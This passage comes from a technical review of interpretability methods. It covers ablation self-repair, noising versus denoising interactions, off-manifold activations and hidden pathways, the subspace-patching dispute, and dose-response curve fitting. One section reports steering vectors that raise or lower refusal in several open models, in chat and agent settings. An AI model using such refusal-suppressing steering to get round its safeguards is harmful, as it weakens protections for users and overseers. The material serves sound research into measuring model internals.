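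They examined 81 later components, mostly neurons, and 68 had a slope reliably different from zero (52 negative and 16 positive). They count these 68 as following the law, but their criterion tests only for a nonzero slope, not for a linear response. Of the other 13, seven had slopes indistinguishable from zero and six narrowly missed significance.

To test whether the response was linear, they fitted each line at doses of 1, 0 and −1, then compared its predictions with new results at doses of 0.5 and −0.5. The lines explained 65% of the variation in the new data in Mistral, 80% in Gemma and 90% in Llama and Qwen. The lines needed separate intercepts for true and false statements; with a shared intercept, the Mistral predictions were worse than guessing each component's average. Parabolas through the same three doses predicted the new data better, reducing the squared error, measured in units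 of the standard error, to about a sixth. The response is therefore measurably curved, but the curvature is small, and including it changed the slopes by less than their margin of error.

The absence of a plateau is less surprising than the earlier experiments on GPT-2 may make it seem, because the cores are in the second half of each network, the response is a difference of logits, and these doses stay between two values that the model produces by itself. Beyond full reversal, the response saturates for most components, and only ten of the 68 stayed on their line.

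Ahmad and colleagues repeated the test on GPT-2 small with the name-copying task, using the circuit published by Wang and colleagues. The core was a pair of heads in layer 9 that copy the name. Ten other heads in the circuit lie in later layers, where a change to the core can reach them. Seven of the ten followed the law, and all seven were counterweights, including five that had been labelled backup heads. Two more heads barely responded. The tenth had a curved response, which became nearly straight when they also held fixed another head between it and the core. The exact count is somewhat sensitive to the method. All ten heads pass with a different reference run, and two of them drop out without the data from the intact model.

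### Whether the compensation was already there

Ahmad and colleagues conclude from these results that ablation doesn't activate backup components. The later components always respond to the core, and ablation only changes what they respond to. The straight lines are good evidence against a switch. A component that stayed idle until the core failed would show a flat stretch near λ = 1 followed by a sudden rise, and Ahmad and colleagues did not find this pattern in the components they tested.

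The models' weights provide some independent support. Later components can be ranked by how closely the directions they read match the direction in which the core writes. This ranking agreed fairly well with the ranking of the slopes, with rank correlations of 0.55 to 0.82 in the four models. However, the alignment does not predict a slope's sign, and it correlates about as strongly with a component's contribution in the intact model as with its slope.

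Their account could also explain why self-repair looked so noisy to Rushing and Nanda. With a fixed slope of −0.4, resampling would produce no apparent compensation when λ happens to be 1 and a rise of 0.8 when it is −1, because the dose differs. But Ahmad and colleagues did not test this on ordinary text, where Rushing and Nanda had observed the noise.

Much of this idea comes from earlier work. Rushing and Nanda found neurons that oppose a head in the intact model and weaken that opposition when the head is removed. McGrath and colleagues reported the same of whole feed-forward blocks and found that the responses were roughly linear. The new parts are the series of doses, the extension to backup heads and the claim that one mechanism is enough. On that last point, the studies disagree about normalisation, which accounted for at most 4.5% of the response in the cases that Ahmad and colleagues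 checked. Both results can be right, because replacing a neuron's value with its partner's does not necessarily reduce the norm of the residual stream, whereas removing a head does.

The word "counterweight" also covers two different kinds of component. The Mistral neuron described above opposes the verdict and then stops opposing it. Another Mistral component has an own value of 0.302 and a slope of −0.083, so it supports the verdict by 0.22 in the intact model and by 0.39 under full reversal. Most people would call this a backup, except that its support grows gradually as the core's signal fades. A straight line with a negative slope rules out a sudden takeover but can't distinguish a standing opponent from a gradual backup. The next section treats backup heads as interactions between components.

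The evidence is also narrow. Apart from the GPT-2 test, it comes from a single task, with the response measured at a single token. Ahmad and colleagues chose the later components because their weights promote or suppress words such as "truth" and "wrong", so the ratio of 52 counterweights to 16 relays is weak evidence about networks in general. They acknowledge that a component with no response in the intact model could still switch on after an ablation elsewhere, and say that finding one would refute their account.

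## How strength changes what an experiment tests: interactions and unnatural states

A larger intervention usually gives a clearer signal, but it can also change what the experiment tests. The further an activation moves from its original value, the more the result may depend on the state of the rest of the network. The network is also more likely to enter a state that no ordinary input produces.

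### Noising and denoising

Researchers call it noising when they patch from the altered (corrupted) prompt into the original (clean) run, and denoising when they patch the other way. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) shows that the two methods estimate different quantities.

Suppose the logit difference is 4 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one. Restoring a component in the corrupted run raises the difference to 0.5, and corrupting the same component in the clean run lowers it to 1.

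| | Component clean | Component corrupted | Effect of the component |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rest of the network clean | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| Rest of the network corrupted | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |

Denoising gives the 0.5, which statisticians call the pure indirect effect (PIE). Noising gives the 3, which Vaidyanathan and colleagues call the natural indirect effect (NIE). The gap between them is the interaction (INT), the amount by which the state of the rest of the network changes the component's effect:

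INT = 4 − 0.5 − 1 + 0 = 2.5, and NIE = PIE + INT = 0.5 + 2.5 = 3.

The total effect of changing the prompt is 4. Of this, 0.5 comes from the component alone, 1 from everything that bypasses it, and 2.5 from the interaction between the two. Every component in a transformer has such a bypass because of the residual stream.

Vaidyanathan and colleagues describe the PIE as the effect that flows exclusively through the component. That description depends on which prompt serves as the baseline. If the clean and corrupted prompts swapped roles, the PIE and NIE would swap sizes, but the interaction would still be 2.5. It seems safer to say that each measures the component's effect in one context, and that the interaction comes from the component and the context jointly.

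### How distance affects the interaction

The size of the interaction has an upper bound:

|INT| ≤ ‖δ_M‖ · ‖δ_B‖ · C.

Here δ_M is the difference between the component's outputs on the two prompts, δ_B is the same difference for everything that bypasses the component, and C is the largest curvature (second derivative) of the output in the region between the four runs. If the later layers respond linearly over that region, there is no interaction, however large δ_M and δ_B are.

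The invented function 0.5m + b + 2.5mb reproduces the numbers above, where m is the state of the component and b the state of the bypass. Each is 0 under the original corrupted prompt and 1 under the clean prompt. A milder corrupted prompt might lower both only to 0.8, which gives an output of 2.8. Restoring the component raises the output to 3.3, and corrupting the component in the clean run gives 3.4. The PIE is still 0.5, but the NIE is now 0.6 and the interaction 0.1. The interaction is proportional to the product of the changes in m and b, so shrinking each change to a fifth shrinks the interaction to a twenty-fifth.

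Weakening only the patch doesn't have this benefit. If the experimenter keeps the original prompts but lowers m from 1 to 0.8 in the clean run, the output falls by 0.6, and interaction accounts for 0.5 of that, the same five-sixths share as before.

Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured this for six attention heads in GPT-2 small on the name-copying task from the previous section. The average interaction grew about linearly as they gradually moved each head's activation from its clean value to its corrupted one. A straight dose-response curve for one component can therefore consist mostly of interaction.

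They also ranked all the heads by NIE and by PIE on several tasks. A rank correlation of 1 would mean that noising and denoising give the same ranking.

| Task in GPT-2 small | Change made by the corrupted prompt | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Subject–verb agreement | One word, between singular and plural | 0.996 |
| Name copying | The two names swap | 0.919 |
| Gender bias | One pronoun | 0.603 |
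| Choosing a later year | The year's last two digits become 01 | 0.513 |
| Name copying | Three new names, none repeated | 0.509 |

Agreement was even lower in some larger models, at 0.15 for name copying in GPT-2 medium and 0.10 for the year task in GPT-2 XL.

Vaidyanathan and colleagues attribute the pattern to how similar the two prompts are in meaning. Wording alone is a poor guide to this similarity, since the prompts in the year task differ in only two digits. The bound depends on distances between activations and on curvature, neither of which can be determined from the text.

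This problem is often absent from some common test models. Tracr, for example, compiles a program directly into a transformer's weights, so researchers know the correct circuit in advance. In 99 of 129 such models, the interaction was essentially zero for every component and input. A patching method that works well on compiled models may therefore do worse on trained ones.

### Effects that do not add up

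The two measures can differ widely for heads in the name-copying circuit. The corrupted prompts in this experiment contain three different names. Head 9.9 means head 9 in layer 9.

| Head | Role | PIE | INT | NIE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9 | Copies the right name | 2.58 | −2.28 | 0.29 |
| 8.6 | Directs attention away from the repeated name | −0.02 | 1.24 | 1.21 |
| 5.5 | Helps to detect the repetition | 0.02 | 1.06 | 1.08 |
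| 10.7 | Pushes towards the wrong name | −1.61 | 0.37 | −1.25 |

Of the model's 144 heads, head 9.9 ranks first by PIE and twelfth by NIE. Its clean output contains the right name, so inserting that output helps even in a corrupted run. Removing it from the clean run does little harm, as expected from the self-repair described in the previous section. Head 8.6 ranks first by NIE and 133rd by PIE. It passes on a signal about the repeated name, which is useless if the rest of the network is processing a prompt with no repeated name.

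A smaller interaction isn't always better. When the corrupted prompt only swaps the two names, noising and denoising rank the heads almost identically, but none of the four heads of the same type as head 5.5 is in the top 26 under noising. The swapped prompt still contains a repeated name, so the test barely involves the heads that detect repeated names.

Individual effects also do not predict what happens when several components change at once. In the year task, ablating one early feed-forward block of GPT-2 small lowers the output by 0.374, and ablating the next lowers it by 0.517. Ablating both lowers it by 1.107, which is 0.216 more than the sum, so ablating either block has a larger effect when the other is already ablated.

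Ablating components together can also have a smaller effect than the sum of their separate effects. Ablating the 26 heads of the name-copying circuit lowers the logit difference by 4.75, and ablating the other 118 lowers it by 1.44. Ablating all 144 lowers it by only 3.68, less than ablating the circuit alone. The heads outside the circuit therefore push the output towards the correct name while the circuit is intact, and towards the wrong name once it is ablated. Testing a circuit by ablating everything else measures the effect of those heads only while the circuit is intact.

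For two components, the joint effect is the sum of the two NIEs plus one interaction between them. A larger group has one interaction for every subset of two or more components. The 26 heads of this circuit have about 67 million such subsets, so nobody can measure them all.

The interaction of a single head with the rest of the network doesn't identify backup heads either. Vaidyanathan and colleagues examined four backup heads that behave like the heads that copy the name. All four had negative interactions, but ablating the main heads changed the effect of three of them by at most 0.02, so a negative interaction doesn't by itself show that a head duplicates the main heads' work. Another backup head, 10.2, had almost no interaction by the single-head measure (−0.07), yet its effect grew from 0.05 to 0.31 when the main heads were ablated. These experiments compare only intact and fully replaced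 heads, so they can't show whether the change is gradual, as Ahmad and colleagues found, or sudden.

### Activations that no input produces

In most of these experiments, each patched component took a value from a real prompt, but the model may never produce that combination of values on its own. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) prove in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks* that repeatedly swapping individual coordinates between activations will eventually create such a combination.

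Suppose the natural activations for some class fill a disc of radius r. Two activations on its edge lie at (r, 0) and (0, r) relative to the centre. Combining the first coordinate of the former with the second coordinate of the latter gives (r, r), which is r√2 from the centre, about 41% farther out than the edge. Each coordinate is within its natural range, so checking one coordinate at a time would miss the problem. Similarly, a very tall person's height and a very light person's weight are both real measurements, but hardly anyone has both. The only sets of natural activations that the proof doesn't cover are boxes whose sides line up with the coordinates.

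Grant and colleagues then measured how far intervened activations were from natural ones for three methods. The first adds the average difference in activations between two classes, and the second replaces activations with a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction. The third, distributed alignment search (DAS), trains one or more directions so that swapping the activation's component along them between prompts gives a predicted answer. For all three methods, the intervened activations were farther from natural activations than two samples of natural activations were from each other. Grant and colleagues stress that this does not show that the methods' conclusions are wrong.

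When natural activations lie on a curve, steering in a straight line moves activations off it. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) contrasts this with manifold steering, which follows a fitted curve or surface. In *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026), activations traced a curve as the mean of a distribution of numbers went from 300 to 700. Steering in a straight line between two parts of the curve gave predictions that didn't match any of the intended distributions, while steering along the curve gave predictions much closer to them. On a straight path, the dose sets both the intended value and the distance from natural activations, so an experimenter can't tell which of them caused a change in the output.

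Some experiments stay closer to natural activations. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) tested steering, patching and added noise in a Gemma 3 model, and reports that altered activations had a cosine above 0.99 with the originals and 0.91 to 1.10 times their length. The high cosine is weaker evidence than it looks, because natural activations from different trials mostly had cosines above 0.997 with each other. A cosine of 0.99 could therefore be unusually low, and a measure that is nearly the same for all inputs can't detect much. A comparison between positions in the same study is more convincing, because general disruption would not explain the result. Patching at one token recovered 24.3% of the model's confidence, while patching at the next recovered none, although both patches changed the activations about equally.

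### Harmless and harmful departures

A departure from natural states is harmless if it has no effect on later computation. If h is the activation and the next weight matrix W maps a change v to zero, then W(h + v) = Wh, and the change doesn't affect the network's behavior. The changes that W maps to zero form its null space.

A departure is harmful if it activates a hidden pathway, meaning a part of the network that is inactive on natural inputs but affects the output under the intervention. Grant and colleagues built a small example with four inputs, h₁ to h₄, and three units:

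- unit 1 = 0.75h₁ + 0.25h₂ + 0.5h₄ − 0.5
- unit 2 = h₂ − 0.5
- unit 3 = h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄

Negative results become zero. The score is the sum of the three units, and a positive score means class A. The natural activations are (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1, 0) for class A, and (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1) for class B. The first class A activation uses unit 1 and the second uses unit 2. Unit 3 is zero on all four activations.

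The average difference between the classes is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5). Adding this vector to (0, 0, 1, 0) gives a score of 0.5, so the classification changes to A as intended, but the whole score comes from unit 3. The network produced this result through a path it never normally uses, yet the experiment appears to confirm that the vector carries the network's distinction between the classes.

Grant and colleagues add the vector only once. For the other activation of class B, (0, 0, 1, 1), larger doses change the route.

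| Dose | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 (hidden) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 |
| 4 | 1 | 1.5 | 4 | 6.5 |

At a dose of 1, the intervention works through a unit that class A uses. At a dose of 2, half of the score comes from the hidden pathway, and at a dose of 4, more than 60% does. Someone who looked only at the score would see it rise with dose and have no reason to suspect that the mechanism had changed.

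Hidden pathways can also change the network's output in contexts that the original test doesn't cover. In an extended version of the network, the shifted activation is still classed as A in most contexts, but a context signal that is normally too weak to matter can change the classification to a third class. Nobody can test every context, so Grant and colleagues recommend reporting any departure outside the null space and trying the intervention in several contexts.

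Whether a departure counts as harmful also depends on the claim. An unusual route may not matter if the claim is that a vector can control a model's answers, but it does matter if the claim is about how the model normally reaches them.

### The dispute over subspace patching

Before Grant and colleagues, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) had argued in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* that methods like DAS, which patch one direction of an activation instead of all of it, can produce hidden pathways by themselves. In their account, training can find a direction that is the sum of two unrelated parts. One part differs between the prompts but doesn't affect the output. The other could affect the output but is dormant, meaning it hardly varies on natural inputs. Patching along the sum uses the variation in the first part to activate the second.

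Their example is a network that copies a number x. Its three hidden units have the values (x, 0, x), and the output is 0 times the first plus 2 times the second plus 1 times the third. The signal normally travels through the third unit. Suppose an experimenter patches from an input of 5 into an input of 1 along the direction (1, 1, 0). The hidden units change from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. The patch produces this output by activating the second unit, which is otherwise always zero, and doesn't change the third, even though the result seems to show where the network stores its number.

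Makelov and colleagues then looked for the same effect in GPT-2 small, on the name-copying task. They trained one direction inside a feed-forward block that earlier work had found unimportant, and another in the residual stream. In the table, "readable part" means what is left of a direction after removing its component in the null space of the weights that read it. A shift of 100% would be just enough to remove the model's average preference for the right name.

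| What they patched | Shift away from the right name | Answers changed |
|---|---|---|
| Whole feed-forward block | −8% | 0.0% |
| Trained direction in the block | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Readable part of that direction | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Trained direction in the stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Readable part of that direction | 127.5% | 63.1% |

Intervening on one direction in the feed-forward block had a large effect, although intervening on the whole block had almost none. Most of the direction's effect disappeared when the part of it that the rest of the network cannot read was removed. This has been called an interpretability illusion. The direction in the residual stream passed the same test.

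Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), a group that includes the developers of DAS, reject the label in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They point out that the third unit of the copying network, which both sides accept as genuine, also fails the test. The unit's readable part moves the output from 1 to only 1.8 instead of 5, which is 20% of the full effect.

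That figure depends on leaving the readable part at its reduced length. Wu and colleagues mention in a footnote that the original code rescales it to length 1, and say that this would make the result worse. Rescaling instead restores the full effect, giving an output of 5. But the illusory direction (1, 1, 0) also produces the full effect, so the rescaled test accepts both. Wu and colleagues are therefore right that the test fails in this network, though not for the reason they give. Makelov and colleagues had warned that the labels in this example are artificial, because rotating the hidden units makes the illusory direction the genuine one.

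The other objections concern the experiments. Wu and colleagues consider a method to have found nothing if it changes only 4.2% of answers, since GPT-2 gets 91.6% of these questions right. Makelov and colleagues argue that several components usually share a signal, so a component matters if intervening on it consistently removes about half of the preference, even if this alone rarely changes the answer. Both points are reasonable, and they differ on whether an effect counts when it is too small to change the answer.

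A further experiment, on factual recall, trained and tested each direction on a single pair of facts. Wu and colleagues object that such a direction may only return the answer it was trained on. This is a serious flaw, but it does not affect the results on names, where the two groups largely agree about the data. When Wu and colleagues ran their own version of the names experiment, DAS changed about 70% of answers when applied to the residual stream and 4% when applied to the feed-forward block.

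Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) prove more generally, in *Whose Effect Is It?*, that for small changes, the effects of patching perpendicular parts of an activation add up to the effect of patching all of it. One part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if the rest has an opposite effect. In the copying network, patching the third unit changes the output by +4, and so does patching along (1, 1, 0). Patching along the remaining perpendicular direction, (1, −1, 0), changes it by −4, so the total is +4. By the same reasoning, since patching the trained direction in GPT-2 has an effect of 46.7% and patching the whole feed-forward block has an effect of −8%, the rest of the block must have an effect of roughly −55%. Makelov and colleagues describe this as an equivalent view of their own result, in which two parts normally cancel and the patch separates them.

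DAS is usually trained to maximize the probability of the target answer, which rewards ever larger effects. On CausalGym, a benchmark for such methods, it typically scores two to three times as high as patching the whole activation. Tanyel and Ayvaz changed only the training objective, to match the effect of changing the whole input. Across 14 models, this removed most of the excess at the last point before the output.

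Training a direction for the largest effect can therefore raise the dose without changing a coefficient. If intervening on the trained direction has more effect than intervening on the whole activation, that isn't evidence that the direction isolates the concept better. It isn't proof of an illusion either, because the direction in GPT-2's residual stream also had more effect than the whole activation and still passed Makelov and colleagues' other checks.

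### Detecting hidden pathways

In an ordinary model, nobody knows which successful interventions worked for the wrong reason. Liu and Chen (2026) addressed this in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* by planting hidden pathways in GPT-2 small, Pythia-1.4B, Pythia-6.9B and Qwen2.5-7B. Each planted unit measures the activation along some direction and responds only above a threshold higher than any value the test prompts produce. Without an intervention, the units are therefore inactive and the model's answers don't change. If an intervention succeeds with the pathways switched on but fails with them off, it worked through the wrong mechanism.

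The study covers 1,405,500 interventions in 928 configurations on two tasks, subject–verb agreement and choosing "he" or "she" for people such as kings. Liu and Chen measure each detection method by its AUROC, the probability that the method scores a random wrong-mechanism success higher than a random genuine one, which is 0.5 for guessing.

Distance from natural activations, the obvious measure, did poorly at separating genuine successes from wrong-mechanism ones. The distance to the nearest natural activation and the distance from the local surface that natural activations form scored 0.21 to 0.46 on the pronoun task and never above 0.62 on either task. Scores below 0.5 mean that the wrong-mechanism successes were closer to natural activations than the genuine ones were. Liu and Chen suggest that a hidden pathway lets a small, ordinary-looking change alter the decision, while a genuine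 success often needs a larger change.

A third measure, Mahalanobis distance, expresses distance in units of natural variation and scored inconsistently, from 0.28 to 0.82. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for models that score text, flags patches as suspicious when this distance exceeds 2. That threshold looks far too low if the library applies its formula as written, because a typical natural activation with 768 dimensions would have a distance of about 28.

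In their own test, Liu and Chen rerun the model with the intervention while clamping every later feed-forward neuron to the range it has in natural runs with the same answer. They measure how much this reduces the logit difference, then divide the reduction by the usual logit difference on natural prompts. If an intervention gives a logit difference of 3, clamping reduces it to 1 and the usual value is 2, the result is (3 − 1)/2 = 1.

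| Planted pathway | AUROC of the clamping test |
|---|---|
| Visible: some neurons leave their natural range | 0.82–1.00 |
| In-range: only the combination of values is unnatural, three larger models | 0.39–0.70 |

The high scores partly follow from the method, since clamping neurons to their range is almost the same as switching a visible pathway off. In-range pathways are a harder test because, as in the disc example, each coordinate is ordinary but the combination is unusual. Moving later activations towards nearby natural ones before clamping raised the scores to between 0.73 and 0.85 in most cases, but the scores on the pronoun task were still only 0.57 in GPT-2 and 0.48 in Qwen.

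The experiment also confirmed that training finds directions that use hidden pathways. When Liu and Chen trained DAS on the pronoun task in models with visible pathways, 81% to 100% of its successes depended mainly on those pathways. Directions trained before the pathways existed could also activate them. Liu and Chen applied these directions at 0.2 to 4 times the normal strength, and in the three larger models the pathways then supplied most of the decision in 31% to 63% of successes. They did not report results separately for each strength, so the results don't show the dose at which the mechanism changes.

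Penalising unnatural activity during training helps somewhat. On the pronoun task in GPT-2, a penalty on unusual activations in later layers cut the share of DAS successes that relied on visible pathways from nearly all to under 5%. The success rate fell only from 94–98% to 87–89%. Grant and colleagues used a penalty that instead pulls each intervened activation towards the average of natural ones with the same intended meaning. This brought a seven-billion-parameter model's activations closer to natural ones without reducing accuracy, though they caution that smaller departures can still activate hidden pathways.

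### Evidence from ordinary models

Planted pathways show what could go wrong. To measure how often it does, Liu and Chen ran the clamping test on the same four models without planting anything. They counted successes in which clamping removed more than a typical natural logit difference. For patching whole activations, adding average differences and ordinary DAS, the share was at most 0.8% in every model and task, and zero in Qwen.

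They then made DAS search in the wrong place by excluding the direction it had originally found, along with the directions of greatest variation. When they excluded only the single direction of greatest variation in Pythia-6.9B, this restricted search succeeded 2,232 times, and the test flagged none of the successes. The most likely explanation is that the genuine signal extends beyond the excluded directions, as Wu and colleagues would expect.

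Qwen2.5-7B was the exception, with about 30% of the restricted search's successes on subject–verb agreement depending on neuron activations outside their natural range, as did 12% to 14% of its successes on pronouns. The neurons involved are all active on natural inputs too, so these successes don't come from silent neurons switching on. Liu and Chen call these cases candidates because clamping can disturb later layers and there is no planted pathway to check against.

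The low rates in GPT-2 and Pythia are reassuring only about wrong mechanisms that use visible pathways. In models with planted pathways, the same criterion flagged 80% to 94% of wrong-mechanism successes that used visible pathways, but at most 2.6% of those that used in-range ones. The test also covers only feed-forward neurons at the last token, while Tanyel and Ayvaz found that the excess effect of trained directions inside the network acts mostly through attention. Unnatural activations are common, but there is still little direct evidence that they mislead researchers who use standard interventions on ordinary models. The tests so far would miss several ways this could happen.

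## Comparing curves: potency, efficacy and variation between inputs

Even if an intervention works through the same mechanism in two settings, its dose-response curves may differ in position, height or steepness. One measurement in each setting can't show which of these differs, so researchers fit a formula to each curve and compare the fitted parameters.

### Fitting a curve

The usual choice is the four-parameter logistic, another name for the Hill equation introduced earlier. Its parameters are the baseline, the upper limit, the midpoint m (the EC50) and the steepness n. Going from 10% to 90% of the full effect requires multiplying the dose by 81^(1/n), which is 81 for n = 1, 9 for n = 2 and 3 for n = 4.

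Fitting software will return four numbers for almost any data, even when the data can't determine them. With only four doses, the formula can often pass through every point, so nothing would reveal a bad fit. Pinto therefore requires at least five doses that cover at least a fourfold range and lie on both sides of the midpoint. In the data from Pinto's own earlier study, only one of 25 pairs of curves met this rule. Spacing matters too. In one of the other pairs, the response rate was 72% at a dose of 4 and zero at doses of 8, 12, 16 and 32. The whole change took place between doses of 4 and 8, where nobody had measured, so the data show little more than that the midpoint lies in that range.

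A fit is also unreliable if the doses stop before the curve levels off. Suppose two curves both have n = 2 and a baseline of zero, but one has an upper limit of 40% and a midpoint of 10, while the other has an upper limit of 90% and a midpoint of 15. Up to a dose of 5 they differ by at most one percentage point, so an experiment that stopped there could not distinguish the more potent intervention from the less potent one with a much larger maximum effect.

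The formula also assumes that the response moves in only one direction. If it rises and then falls because the text collapses, the software may fit the fall instead of the rise. This happened in one of Pinto's cases, described below.

### Why a ratio at one dose misleads

Suppose the response R to an intervention at dose d follows R = d⁴/(d⁴ + m⁴) in two settings, with the midpoint m at 4 in the first and 5 in the second. Both curves start at zero, have the same steepness and level off at 100%.

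| Dose | First setting | Second setting | Second ÷ first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4% | 0.2% | 0.41 |
| 3 | 24% | 11% | 0.48 |
| 5 | 71% | 50% | 0.70 |
| 8 | 94% | 87% | 0.92 |
| 16 | over 99% | 99% | 0.99 |

The intervention seems to lose half its effect in the second setting at a dose of 3, but to keep nearly all of it at a dose of 8. The two curves differ only in their midpoints, and a 25% higher dose in the second setting would produce exactly the same effect as in the first.

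A loss of efficacy can produce the same ratio. If the second setting had a midpoint of 4 but an upper limit of 48%, the ratio would be 0.48 at every dose. An experimenter who tested only a dose of 3 could not tell a loss of efficacy from a loss of potency, although a higher dose would overcome only the loss of potency.

Some researchers compare slopes instead. Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, measured the average logit difference at seven coefficients from −1.5 to 1.5 and fitted a straight line. They called the line's slope the steerability, and the ratio of two such slopes the relative steerability. A slope uses more of the data than a measurement at a single dose, but a straight line has no midpoint or upper limit, so its slope can't separate potency from efficacy either.

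### Midpoints in chat and agent settings

Pinto compared eight pairs of whole curves for refusal, from six models, across two settings. Each vector came from chat data, and Pinto applied it unchanged to the same 200 requests in both settings. Some vectors increased refusal and others decreased it. The agent setting used the ReAct format, in which written reasoning alternates with tool calls and their results.

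| Model and direction | Agent midpoint ÷ chat midpoint | Shift distinguishable from zero? |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, more refusal | 1.21 | yes |
| Qwen2.5-3B, more refusal | 0.99 | no |
| OLMo-2-7B, less refusal | 0.69 | yes |
| Qwen2.5-7B, more refusal | 0.63 | yes |
| Gemma-3-12B, more refusal | 0.62 | yes |
| Qwen2.5-7B, less refusal | 0.36 | yes |
| Starling-7B, less refusal | 0.95 | excluded |
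| OLMo-2-7B, more refusal | 2.22 | excluded |

The Llama model needed a higher dose as an agent than in chat, while four other pairs needed a lower one, so no single correction would convert a chat dose into an agent dose for every model.

The ratio of agent effect to chat effect crossed 1 in all five pairs that Pinto could score. Gemma was added to the study after that analysis. The ratio ranged from 0.07 to 1.11 for Llama and from 2.01 to 0.91 for Qwen2.5-3B, even though Qwen2.5-3B's midpoints hardly differed. Opposite shifts in midpoint could also give nearly the same ratio. It was 1.00 for Llama at one dose and 1.04 for Qwen2.5-7B at another, with overlapping confidence intervals. Both doses were well above the midpoints, where curves with similar upper limits give a ratio near 1 whichever way the midpoint has moved.

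Averaging over doses did not remove the ambiguity. For Llama, the ratio of the areas under the two curves was 0.97, which suggests a slightly weaker effect in the agent setting, but the ratio at the highest dose was 1.11, which suggests a stronger one. Both ratios differed from 1 by more than sampling error.

However, a shift in midpoint can't be the whole explanation. In the invented example above, the ratio approaches 1 but never crosses it. It can cross only if the curves also differ in baseline, steepness or height. Pinto's tests are consistent with this, since in three of the five pairs the shift at a quarter of the full effect differed from the shift at three-quarters.

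### A midpoint produced by collapse

The largest upward shift in the table, for OLMo-2-7B, is an artefact. In the agent setting, the response rose to 0.995 at a dose of 30, then dropped to about zero at 43 because the text had collapsed. Only 23% of replies were coherent at 30, and 1% at 43. The software fitted a falling curve with its midpoint at 37, an untested dose, which put the agent midpoint 20 units above the chat midpoint. When Pinto instead compared where the measured curves first crossed the halfway level, the agent crossing was 3.6 units below the chat crossing.

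The treatment of missing data made the problem worse. At a dose of 43, none of the 200 chat replies and only two agent replies were coherent, so that dose appeared only in the agent curve. That point's uncertainty was undefined, and the software replaced it with the smallest value it allowed, which gave the least reliable point the greatest weight.

Pinto had set a rule in advance to exclude any pair in which either midpoint lies above the dose at which the steering vector separates the two settings no better than random directions do. The rule removed this pair and the Starling pair. The exclusion is credible partly because this pair would have been the strongest evidence for upward shifts, so removing it weakened Pinto's case.

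### Comparing midpoints across models

In raw coefficients, the chat midpoints of the six remaining pairs ran from 4.8 in Llama to 2,320 in Gemma, a 479-fold spread. Converting them to relative strength, by dividing each by the typical length of the model's activations, cut the spread to 21.7-fold. Pinto describes this as removing about 96% of the difference, but on a log scale it removes only about half, because 21.7 is close to the square root of 479. The same conversion had reduced the spread among the five pairs without Gemma from about 6.8-fold to 2.7-fold, which met Pinto's target of less than tenfold, but adding Gemma raised the spread above that target.

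The ratio of two midpoints within one model avoids this problem, because the unit cancels. Gemma's midpoint fell by 886 units, while the midpoint of Qwen2.5-7B, steered towards refusal, fell by only 12. The two shifts are almost identical as ratios, at 0.62 and 0.63. Raw units can also create false patterns. Pinto had used a correlation of 0.89 across seven pairs to explain why two ways of estimating the shift disagreed. Expressing the disagreements as fractions of the shift reduced the correlation to 0.32.

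Differences in activation length don't explain the shifts between chat and agent settings either. Activations were 9% to 14% shorter in the agent setting, which makes any given coefficient a larger relative dose there, so all the agent midpoints should have been slightly lower. But Llama's was higher, and the two for Qwen2.5-7B were lower by 37% and 64%, far more than the change in length would produce. The vector also moved Llama's activations 19% further per unit of coefficient in the agent setting, which should have lowered Llama's midpoint too.

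Pinto tried to forecast the shifts by measuring, before a model generates any text, how sensitive its predictions are to steering. This measurement ranked the first five models' shifts perfectly. For Gemma, Pinto predicted in advance that the midpoint would shift upward, by more than Llama's relative to activation length, but it moved clearly downward. The earlier data had given reason to doubt the forecast, because on four models it was nearly perfect under one choice of normalisation but worse than guessing the average under every choice judged defensible in Pinto's own audit.

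### How much the shifts show

The claim that midpoints move in both directions depends on Llama, the only model whose midpoint rose. When Pinto dropped the doses above the cutoff used for exclusions, Llama's shift stayed positive, but its confidence interval just included zero. The study was also more likely to miss upward shifts than downward ones, because a higher agent midpoint is more likely to fall in the range where text collapses. One upward shift among five models is therefore weak evidence of how common such shifts are.

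There is moderately strong evidence that the curves differ mainly in position. A model that stretched the dose axis fitted better than one that stretched the response axis in all five pairs tested, but it was clearly better in only three when the doses above the cutoff were excluded. The size of a shift varied by a factor of up to three depending on the formula, while its direction was much more stable. The fitted upper limits differed by no more than 0.013, but this agreement is less informative than it seems because, when steering drives a rate down, both curves end near zero regardless of how far each had to fall.

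A midpoint can also be lower because the prompt starts closer to the target answer. As the earlier example with logit differences showed, such a prompt reaches 50% at a lower dose even if the effect per unit is unchanged. Pinto acknowledges that the midpoint depends on both the starting point and the effect per unit. The chat and agent settings also differed in more than format, because only the chat prompt contained an instruction to comply. Pinto planned to edit the agent format while holding the task fixed but never ran that experiment, so the cause of the shifts remains unknown.

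### What an average over prompts hides

Suppose each of ten prompts switches completely from the old behaviour to the new one, the first at a coefficient of 1, the second at 2, and so on up to 10. The average response rises gradually, by 10 percentage points per unit, even though each prompt switches abruptly. At a coefficient of 5, half of the prompts have switched completely and the other half haven't changed at all.

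Ten other prompts might each show the behaviour with a probability of 10% at a coefficient of 1, 20% at 2, and so on. Their average is the same as the first set's, but none of them is reliable below a coefficient of 10, whereas an experimenter can produce the behaviour reliably in the first set by using the lowest dose that works for each prompt. To tell the two sets apart, the experimenter has to measure each prompt separately, either by sampling several replies at each dose or by recording the logits.

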